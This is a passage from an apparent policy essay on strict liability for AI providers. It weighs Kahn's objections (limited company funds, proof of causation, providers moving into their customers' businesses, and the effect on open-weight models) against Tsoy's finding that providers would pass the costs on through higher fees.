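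Kahn warns that strict liability might not work. A company can't pay more than it has, so the rule may need compulsory insurance behind it. Victims would still have to show that the AI caused their loss, which is the difficulty in the Workday case. And if deployers already pay for an accident, moving part of the bill to the provider may achieve little. Tsoy finds that the provider would raise its fees to cover it, leaving safety investment and profits unchanged. New liability, for harm that nobody pays for now, would increase investment if more safety work could prevent most of that harm. If it couldn't, the liability would mainly reduce profits, leaving less money for safety.

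Kahn also objects that AI companies might move into their customers' businesses. A provider that had to pay for a bank's misuse of its model might prefer to assess borrowers itself, so that it could control the system prompt and the reviewers. That could make each decision safer, but it would drive out the specialised sellers that are best placed to validate a model for a single use.

Strict liability could also discourage open-weight models. Their developers can't see how people use downloaded copies or recall a dangerous one, and they may earn nothing from most copies. Somebody already pays for the damage a free model causes, which is an argument for making the developer liable. But much of the benefit also goes to outsiders, such as a small lender that can run the model cheaply and keep the same version for years. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but could charge for almost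 none of the benefit might withdraw a model that does more good than harm.
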